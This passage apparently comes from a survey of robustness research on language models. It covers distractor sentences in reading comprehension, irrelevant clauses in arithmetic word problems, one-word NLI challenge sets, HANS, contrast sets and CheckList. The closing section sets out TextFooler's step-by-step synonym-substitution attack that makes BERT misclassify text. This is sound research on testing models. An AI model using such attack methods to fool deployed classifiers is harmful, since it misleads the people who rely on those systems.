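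Their error analysis fits this explanation. If a model is matching words, it should do best when the sentence containing the true answer matches the question better than the distractor does. BiDAF Ensemble answered correctly despite the distractor more often when the original paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. A run of four words from the question appeared in the paragraph in 41.5% of the cases the model got right and 21.0% of those it got wrong.

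Training on distractors protected a BiDAF model mainly against distractors of the same kind. After retraining with raw AddSent sentences (before human correction), the model scored 70.4 on AddSent, up from 34.8, and lost less than a point on the original paragraphs. But when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly above the 34.3 of a model that had never seen distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject false answers it had seen in training, such as Jeff Dean.

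### A result that outlived its models

Researchers kept citing these scores long after better systems had appeared. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objects that many of them presented the result as a fact about language models in general. One of his examples is an award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen, which uses the result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". All sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested predate BERT and the practice of training a network on a large body of general text before adapting it to a task.

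Bowman compares the best-performing model from the 2017 study with two later ones, using scores that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020.

| Model | Year | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet Ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On AddSent, ReasoNet fell 61 points short of a perfect score and XLNet-Base fell 31 short, so errors had roughly halved in two years. The distractor lowered ReasoNet's score by 42 points and XLNet-Base's by 20, which is still a large loss. Even a randomly chosen distractor lowered XLNet-Base's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 for people. The table supports Bowman's complaint that the 2017 numbers no longer described the best systems, but it doesn't show that the weakness had gone. It stops at models from 2019 because Bowman knew of no results from newer ones.

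The same delay affects much of the research on how models fail. Bowman randomly sampled ten of the papers analysing pretrained models at a major 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Readers who compare the newest systems' successes with published failures are therefore often comparing different generations of models, which can perform very differently. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, reached 96%.

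Bowman also worries that a company seeing its system work well will have little reason to trust researchers who say it can't understand language, and may then ignore the same researchers' warnings about real harms.

### An irrelevant clause in an arithmetic problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied much the same design to arithmetic. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. (A later section covers what happens when only the names and numbers change.) For a test called GSM-NoOp, they gave the problems an extra statement that sounds relevant but should not change the calculation. In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.

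In one arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$. Both OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The prompts for every model included eight solved examples before each problem and an instruction to work step by step. OpenAI's o1 models also reason at length before they reply.

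| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It is measured in percentage points from the model's 83.7% accuracy on the original GSM8K. The table's baseline is instead accuracy on the same templates without the clause, which is a closer comparison.

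Solved examples did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight worked versions of the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. Some models did no better, although several that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a good deal. Examples that contained irrelevant clauses made no difference to Llama 3 8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. They suspect that the training problems contained only information needed for the solution.

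### Could a reader take the clause as relevant?

A distractor test is fair only if the added text leaves the answer unchanged. Jia and Liang checked this by hand for 100 of BiDAF Ensemble's failures and found one distractor that could count as an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Arithmetic problems are harder to alter fairly, because school problems seldom include a number for no reason, and someone used to them will look for a use for each one.

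This objection does not apply to the kiwi item, because small kiwis still count toward the total. In another GSM-NoOp item, Liam buys school supplies at prices described as current. The task is to find how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is \$291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered \$261.90. The word "assuming" suggests that the 10% matters, but the total depends only on current prices, so the model's answer is still wrong.

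A third item is harder to defend because its wording is ambiguous. Loaves cost \$9 each and muffins \$3, and "we" buy ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $90 - 30 = 60$ dollars. Both o1 models removed the donated items first and got $63 - 24 = 39$. Donating bread doesn't change what it cost, but the "if" makes the donation sound like a condition of the question, so a person could reasonably decide that the question covers only the items left over.

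Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores on these items, so we can't tell from their results how often people would make the same choice. Jia and Liang used human scores to tell whether errors came from misleading text or from the models. Outsiders also can't count the ambiguous items because, according to Qu and Gomes (2026) in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, the original GSM-NoOp set was never made public.

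Qu and Gomes built a replacement. A language model proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was plausible enough to distract but didn't change the answer. They also made a control version, in which a neutral description of the same length contained the same numbers. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024. In 346 pairs of problems, it solved the control version but failed the one with the distracting clause. The extra length and numbers can't explain those failures, so the clause's apparent meaning must matter, although the control can't show whether a person would have read it the same way.

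The failures were also concentrated. Qu and Gomes collected 720 wrong answers in which the model had used the distractor's number in its reasoning, and these came from only 37 of the original 100 templates. Some clauses evidently mislead this model far more than others, so the average drop depends heavily on who wrote the clauses.

To find where the model goes wrong, they ran it on a problem it had failed and replaced its activations for the problem text, at one layer, with those from the control version. Up to the 22nd of the model's 80 layers, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by the 36th layer it restored only a tenth. Their other experiments suggest that the model chooses which operations to use between those layers, before it fills in the numbers. If so, it fails because it plans the wrong calculation rather than because it misreads a number or makes an arithmetic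 mistake.

They also doubled the output of 134 attention heads that seemed to steer the model away from the distractor. Attention heads are components that pass information between positions in the text. This change corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling a similar number of random heads from other layers corrected 19%, so only part of the gain is specific to the heads they identified.

### Longer reasoning and what it costs

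In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, o1-preview lost half as many points as GPT-4o, possibly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to identify irrelevant numbers. Later studies are less encouraging.

In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added distractors to two sets of arithmetic problems in Bangla. Some distractors gave quantities belonging to another person or place, some gave an irrelevant property of the objects in the problem, and some described events with no net effect, such as a cancelled plan. GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker checked that the answers stayed the same. The results below are for the larger set, MSVAMP. The token counts are the number of tokens each model wrote per problem.

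| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, distractors | Tokens, clean | Tokens, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% | 13.0% | 336 | 710 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% | 48.7% | 518 | 612 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 78.2% | 63.1% | 1,767 | 3,522 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 81.1% | 66.9% | 1,802 | 3,534 |

The reasoning models lost fewer points than the others but still lost 14 to 15, and the distractors doubled the length of their answers. With distractors, Qwen 3 8B wrote nearly six times as much as Gemma 3 12B. Because the models also differ in training, the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from longer reasoning. On the smaller set, the two Qwen 3 models lost 17.5 and 19.9 points.

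Much larger models have the same difficulty in Bangla. In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) found that the accuracy of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when a problem contained two distractors.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on harder material in English. They paired each question with an unrelated document, an unrelated chat, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

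| Model | AIME, clean | AIME, unrelated document | AIME, lookalike | GPQA, clean | GPQA, unrelated document | GPQA, lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 66.7 | 39.9 | 60.7 |

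AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points and the smaller differences mean little. Gemini's 12-point loss on GPQA when an unrelated document was added is stronger evidence. A reader might have a reason to include a donated loaf in a sum, but would have little reason to use a random document in a physics question, so ambiguity can't account for every distractor effect in reasoning models. However, these models date from 2025, and Bowman's warning applies to their scores as much as to those from 2017.

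The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, needs care. It belongs to the weakest model tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it combines eleven different tests by a harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{11}{\sum_{i=1}^{11} 1/s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on test $i$. One score near zero pulls this mean down sharply. With lookalike distractors, the model's score on a test of handling retail customers fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%.

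Lee and colleagues also found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning seems to come from examining text that looks useful. The longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a confusing problem could produce both.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), studied how reasoning length affects accuracy, with detailed results for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. They then designed tasks to make accuracy fall as a model reasons for longer. One of their problems begins "You have a cat and a dog" and adds a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. Their results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy,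 but because they were looking for such cases, the results don't show that it usually does.

Al Nazi and colleagues reduced the damage using fewer tokens by training Gemma 3 12B to write out each problem as a graph of quantities and operations, marking the quantities that the answer doesn't need. An ordinary program then did the calculation. On MSVAMP with distractors, Gemma scored 66.8%, almost the same as Qwen 3 8B, and used 356 tokens where Qwen used 3,534. Gemma's accuracy was still 12 points lower than on clean problems. In an earlier phase of training, leaving out the marks for unneeded quantities lowered accuracy with distractors from 65.4% to 60.4%, so most of the benefit did not depend on them.

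Lee and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its output. They rewarded correct answers and, in one version, also rewarded picking out the useful information from the surrounding text. With lookalike distractors, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 37.8 when they rewarded only correct answers, and to 42.3 when they rewarded both. However, the same procedure produced the lookalike passages for training and testing, so the gain may not carry over to other distractors, as was mostly the case with Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF.

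## One-word changes in sentence inference

Jia and Liang concluded that reading-comprehension systems were matching words instead of comparing meanings. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, looked for a similar weakness in systems that compare two sentences by changing only one word at a time.

The task is natural language inference (NLI). A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar in the street":

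- "A man is playing an instrument" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is.
- "A man is asleep in bed" is a contradiction, because the premise rules it out.
- "A man is playing for money" is neutral, because the premise leaves it open.

The standard collection was SNLI, which has 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. The labels are based on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event, so "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi", even though a president can visit both states. Older NLI collections didn't use this assumption, so the pair would have been labeled neutral under their rules.

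A system can do fairly well on SNLI without comparing the sentences. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, report 69.0% accuracy for a network that sees only the hypotheses, compared with 34.2% for always choosing the most common label. The crowdworkers' habits make many labels predictable. For example, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, cite a finding that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment pairs.

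### Replacing one word

Glockner and colleagues took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise, or occasionally a short phrase. Most replacements came from word lists on websites for people learning English. Some antonyms came from WordNet, a database that records how English words are related. Three of the resulting pairs are:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
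|---|---|---|
| A little girl is very sad. | A little girl is very unhappy. | entailment |
| The man is holding a saxophone | The man is holding an electric guitar | contradiction |
| A couple drinking wine | A couple drinking champagne | neutral |

A sentence always entails an exact copy of itself. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" in the copy preserves the entailment label, while replacing "saxophone" with "electric guitar" changes it. A system that still answers "entailment" after the second replacement is overstable.

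Every replacement word also occurred somewhere in SNLI's training set, so no system could fail because a word was new to it. The words ranged in frequency from "Portugal", which occurred in a single training example, to "man", which occurred in 248,051. A program discarded hypotheses with unlikely word combinations, such as "Michael Syria" in place of "Michael Jordan".

Three crowdworkers then checked each pair. They said whether the two sentences described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. A pair counted as contradiction if the events differed, neutral if the event was the same but the hypothesis added information, and entailment if it added none. The majority decided the label, but one complaint about grammar was enough to discard a pair. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would get 94.1% of the remaining 8,193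 pairs right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test, so the new pairs should have been easier.

| System | SNLI test | One-word test |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet rule | not tested | 85.8% |

The first three systems are neural networks trained on SNLI. KIM is a version of ESIM that also receives the WordNet relations between words. The WordNet rule looks up the relation between the original word and its replacement and picks the matching label, without any training.

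Adding WordNet to ESIM, which produces the model KIM, raised the score by 17.9 points on the one-word test but only 0.7 on SNLI. ESIM evidently lacked information about how words relate, and SNLI's own test hardly measured this. Some of the one-word test's antonyms also came from WordNet, which could have favored KIM, but KIM beat ESIM by only about four points on those 706 pairs, so most of its lead came from other pairs.

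### Which words the systems confused

The average hides large differences between kinds of words.

| Kind of word | Example | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | red, blue | 85.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 15.2% | 25.4% | 70.8% |
| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 2.1% | 21.0% | 56.6% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 31.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 97.5% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

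Photo captions mention colours more often than planets. To see whether such differences affected ESIM's accuracy, Glockner and colleagues counted how often each contradictory word pair appeared in SNLI's training contradictions, with the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. They then compared the counts with the model's accuracy.

| Times in training contradictions | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
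|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM seems to have learned which words exclude each other largely one pair at a time. Fifty countries make 2,450 ordered pairs, and no collection of photo captions will cover them all. Adding MultiNLI, which has more varied texts, to the training data raised ESIM's score from 65.6% to 74.9%.

A second cause is how these networks represent words. Each word starts as a list of numbers calculated from general text, and words used in similar contexts, such as Mexico and Peru, get similar lists. Decomposable Attention keeps these lists fixed during training, and its accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2% for moderately similar words to 20.2% for the most similar ones.

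The design of the network matters as well. Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, trained two other networks, InferSent and their own HBMP, on SNLI. InferSent matched ESIM's total of 65.6%, but it got 77.2% of the country pairs right and HBMP got 81.2%, compared with ESIM's 25.4%. All three had seen the same training pairs, so missing data can't fully explain ESIM's low score. ESIM and Decomposable Attention line up each word with similar words in the other sentence, which may lead them to treat Mexico and Peru as a match. InferSent and HBMP summarise each sentence separately before comparing them. They did no better on ordinals, though, with 7.4% and 4.5%.

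### Always answering "contradiction"

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that ignored both sentences and always answered "contradiction" would score

$$\frac{7164}{8193} = 87.4\%.$$

That is higher than every system Glockner and colleagues tested, including the WordNet rule. On SNLI's own test set, where the three labels are about equally common, the same program would score 33%.

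Glockner and colleagues warned about this bias themselves. They wrote that it made the set unfit for training or as a main test of NLI, and recommended using it only alongside SNLI's test. Even then the total is a poor way to rank systems, because a system gains points simply by leaning towards "contradiction". Counting the 894 synonym pairs and the 7,299 other pairs equally gives a fairer comparison. The category scores are enough to calculate it:

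| System | Synonym pairs | All other pairs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 97.5% | 46% | 72% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.1% | 59% | 73% |
| ESIM | 99.7% | 61% | 81% |
| KIM | 92.1% | 82% | 87% |
| WordNet rule | 70.5% | 88% | 79% |

The program that always answers "contradiction" would get nearly all the synonym pairs wrong and nearly all the others right, so its average would be about 50%. KIM moves ahead of the WordNet rule, and ESIM narrowly does too.

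The networks that failed must have missed thousands of contradictions, because the imbalance would have raised their scores if they had leaned towards "contradiction". Glockner and colleagues infer from the high synonym scores that the networks answered "entailment" whenever the two sentences shared most of their words. This is plausible, but they don't report which wrong labels the networks chose, and some of the errors may have been "neutral".

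### Is the training data or the model at fault?

ESIM's failures on rare pairs suggest gaps in its training data, while its failures on countries seem to come partly from its design. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed an experiment to separate these explanations and applied it to challenge sets, which are test sets built to isolate one skill or kind of error.

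They first train a model on the original data and measure its accuracy on both the original test and the challenge set. Then they continue training it on a small number of challenge items, at most 1,000, and measure both again on items it hasn't seen. They distinguish three outcomes:

1. The model now does well on both tests. It was able to learn the skill, and the original training data had too few examples of it.
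2. Neither score changes much. The model can't adapt even after seeing examples, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
3. The score on the original test falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The two sets then conflict in some way, perhaps because one has a different mix of labels or contains phrases that give the answer away.

Five of their six challenge sets came from an earlier collection of NLI "stress tests". The sixth used Jia and Liang's distractors.

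| Challenge set | What it contains | Effect of further training | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM recovers over 90% of the loss after 100 items | training data |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM recovers over 90% of the loss after 100 items | training data |
| Spelling | misspelled words | little change | model |
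| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | little change | model |
| Numbers | pairs that compare quantities | ESIM recovers all of the loss after 100 items, but does worse on the original test | conflict between the sets |
| Distractors | a misleading sentence after the passage | BiDAF recovers over 60% of the loss after 400 items, but loses 7% on the original test | conflict between the sets |

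ESIM can't have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues examined the numbers set and found that three rules, which involve no calculation, are enough to label 82% of it:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This labels 1,235 pairs, all correctly.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
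3. For the rest, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

The model had probably learned rules of this kind, which then caused errors on ordinary sentences. So the same experiment can reveal a badly built challenge set as well as a weak model.

The other outcomes are less clear than the scheme suggests. When further training doesn't help, the model may need more of it. Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN did learn to translate misspelled words when they added errors throughout its training data. On the length set, ESIM had lost only 2.5 points before further training, so there was little to recover.

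A fall on the original test can also come from the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, and reported the one that gave the best challenge score. Richardson and colleagues instead chose the settings with the best average over the two tests,

$$M_* = \arg\max_{M}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{\text{challenge}}(M) + S_{\text{original}}(M)\big),$$

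where $S$ is a model's score on each test. They used pairs that require simple logic, such as "Dave has only visited Israel" and "Dave didn't visit Russia" (an entailment). With this method BERT's accuracy on the logic pairs rose from below 50% to 98.0%, and it lost only 1.3 points on MultiNLI. ESIM reached 86.4% and lost 5.9 points on MultiNLI. BERT could therefore acquire this skill at little cost, whereas the older network still had to give something up.

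Liu and colleagues didn't try their method on the one-word test, and they would have learned little from doing so. They point out that if nearly all the challenge items have the same label, a model can succeed by learning to give that label. After training on a hundred of Glockner and colleagues' pairs, a network might have learned only to answer "contradiction", which would raise its score to 87% without any new knowledge of words.

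### BERT and the limits of knowing words

A fairer check is to test a different model without training it on the challenge items. Richardson and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI alone and gave it the one-word test. It scored 94.3%, about the same as the human estimate, while ESIM scored 68.7% and Decomposable Attention 49.9%. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) instead used MultiNLI to train two sizes of BERT and two of a related model called MT-DNN. The four models scored between 92.2% and 94.8%.

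BERT can't have reached 94.3% just by favouring "contradiction". At that score, it made about 467 errors. Even if all of these were on the 1,029 entailment and neutral pairs, BERT would still have labelled 562 of those pairs correctly, or 55%. If all the errors were on contradictions, it would have labelled 93% of the contradictions correctly.

SNLI had not changed, so the missing knowledge must have come from elsewhere. Chien and Kalita think the most likely source is BERT's pretraining on general text. The two BERT models they tested were only two points apart, so the model's size made little difference.

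Yet BERT still relied on shared words in other kinds of sentences. Chien and Kalita also ran the models on HANS, a challenge set that McCoy and colleagues published in 2019. In HANS the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, sometimes in a way that changes who did what:

- Shared words: "The managers were advised by the athlete" does not entail "The managers advised the athlete".
- Shared sequence: "The ball by the bed rolled" does not entail "The bed rolled".
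- Shared clause: "If the boys slept, they would not eat" does not entail "The boys slept".

The table gives accuracy on pairs like these, where "entailment" is the wrong answer.

| Model | Shared words | Shared sequence | Shared clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| BERT, base | 54.7% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| BERT, large | 83.4% | 31.4% | 44.7% |
| MT-DNN, large | 88.1% | 31.2% | 22.9% |

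On the HANS pairs where "entailment" was correct, all of these models scored above 90%. ESIM answered "entailment" almost every time, which supports Glockner and colleagues' explanation of its errors. BERT's base version had labelled 92.2% of the one-word pairs correctly, so it could distinguish a saxophone from a guitar, but it still answered "entailment" to most sentences like the one about the ball and the bed. Model size affected the results on HANS, unlike on the one-word test.

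### Contrast sets and CheckList

A challenge set usually covers one weakness that its builders already suspect. Gardner and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any task, so they recommend that the people who build a test set also change some of its items by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct answer. In one of their examples, "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", she was picked first and followed the progression afterward. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events.

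The original and its altered neighbours form a contrast set. Write $C(x)$ for the set around an item $x$, and $y'$ for the correct answer to each member $x'$. A model $h$ is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right, so its consistency over $N$ sets is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{h(x') = y' \ \text{for every}\ (x', y') \in C(x_i)\}.$$

This consistency measure resembles worst-case accuracy, except that the correct answer can differ between members of a set. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero if every set contains at least two different correct answers. Using this measure would have avoided the label problem in the one-word test.

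Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets by altering items from ten existing datasets, including reading comprehension, film reviews and questions about pairs of photographs. Models did worse on the altered items than on the originals, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 good items in about a week. The team didn't select items based on whether a particular model failed on them, because such a set would reflect that model's quirks. They caution that a contrast set can reveal errors but can't prove that a model has the ability being tested, because no one can write out every relevant variation.

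CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests more cases by generating them from templates. A tester lists the abilities a system should have and writes sentence patterns for each, and a program fills in the blanks. For spatial reasoning, a pattern might be "The [object] is to the left of the [object]". Because items from the same template differ only in the filled-in words, a competent system should treat them alike.

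*Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) applied CheckList to NLI. On the standard MultiNLI test, BERT scored 84.5%, and two later models of the same general type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, scored 90.2% and about 91%. On the CheckList templates, DeBERTa did only slightly better than RoBERTa, and often got some items from a template right and others wrong. Training RoBERTa on more data, including pairs that people had written to fool a model, made it more consistent but improved its accuracy on the templates by only 2.9%. It still had trouble with spatial and numerical reasoning, among other things.

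### Newer language models

People usually give today's language models NLI problems as written questions, without first training them on SNLI, so the labels may be a source of error. A model that has never seen SNLI's same-event convention could reasonably label the saxophone and guitar pair "neutral", since a man might hold both. It would then fail many items on the one-word test for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Even the crowdworkers, who knew the convention, agreed less about contradictions than about entailments (0.61 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

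*Lost in Inference* (2024) found that language models did poorly on most NLI collections without solved examples and significantly better with just one. Further improvement was marginal after three or four. One example can teach a model little about language, so a low score without examples may come partly from misinterpreting the labels.

Models of similar size can also differ greatly on the same task. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested small language models on 42,000 NLI prompts about negation, without giving them examples. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 did the task reliably, and OLMo 3 and Granite managed parts of it. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave the same label to nearly every prompt. On a test with labels as unbalanced as those in Glockner and colleagues' test, a model that did this could score 87% or 12%, depending on which label it repeated.

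*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025), a closer successor to the one-word test, also tests two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It replaces a word that the premise and hypothesis share, making the same change in both. For instance, if both sentences mention a girl, both might mention a woman instead. The relation between the sentences stays the same, so the label does too. Five older language models suggested the replacements, and a filter kept only those at least as likely in context as the original word. After manual checks, the researchers dropped one model's suggestions. In a later sample, between 91% and 100% of the items from each collection passed.

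The two language models saw six solved examples before each problem. On the original test items they scored up to 20% lower than models trained for NLI. When each pair counted separately, all the models were about as accurate on the altered pairs as on the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues also used a second measure, which counted an original problem as solved only if a model got a minimum share of its variants right. Most models fell below their original accuracy once that minimum passed roughly 50%, and Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude from this that the models generalise poorly.

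That 50% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Let $s_i$ be the share of problem $i$'s variants that a model gets right, and $t$ the required minimum. The share of $N$ problems that count as solved is

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge t\}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 A(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i.$$

If every problem has the same number of variants, the average of $A(t)$ over all possible minimums equals the model's ordinary accuracy on the variants. Since that accuracy was close to the accuracy on the originals, $A(t)$ has to drop below the accuracy on the originals at some point, even for a very good model, unless the model gets either all or none of each problem's variants right. How far $A(t)$ falls at high minimums is more informative, and the two language models' scores fell especially steeply there. Harmless word changes often changed their answers,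 which is oversensitivity rather than the overstability that Glockner and colleagues found.

Both models date from 2024 and have fewer than ten billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to how the strongest systems perform. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested larger models from OpenAI on NLI problems about the meaning of phrasal constructions, which are harder than single-word swaps. GPT-4o and o1-preview did well even without examples. Adding a few solved examples from SNLI did not improve performance, but examples from the new task helped GPT-4o.

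## Automatic synonym substitution against text classifiers

Glockner and colleagues took their replacement words from lists, without looking at how any system responded. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that instead tries out replacements on the classifier it is attacking. It made BERT fail on most of the texts it altered. Later researchers asked people to read such texts and found that many no longer meant the same as the originals.

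### How TextFooler alters a film review

One of Jin and colleagues' examples is a sentence from an unfavourable film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler has black-box access to the classifier, including its confidence scores, and works in five steps.

1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the original label falls. Suppose the classifier is 95% sure that the full sentence is negative, but only 70% sure without "contrived". That word then has an importance of 0.25.
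2. It takes the most important word and lists up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where a list of numbers represents each word.
3. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards those that change the sentence too much. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, provides the similarity score.
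5. It runs the surviving versions through the classifier. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and returns to step 2 with the next word.

In symbols, the importance of a word $w$ in a sentence $X$ with label $Y$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}),$$

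where $F_Y$ is the classifier's confidence in $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the sentence without $w$. If deleting the word already changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label, which moves the word up the ranking. It leaves out common words such as "the" and "when".

Both similarity checks use the cosine between two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

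which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge.

After synonym substitution, the film review read, "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The substitutions changed an LSTM classifier's prediction, although a reader would still take the sentence as a complaint.

### BERT's accuracy and the first human check

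Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 items from each of seven collections. Five of them are shown here.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
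| News items, sorted by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

On single sentences from film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of 86.6%. Much of that drop depends on the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the sentences correctly. The sentence-similarity check seems to have ruled out few replacements that would have caused errors, because removing it lowered accuracy only from 11.5% to 6.2%.

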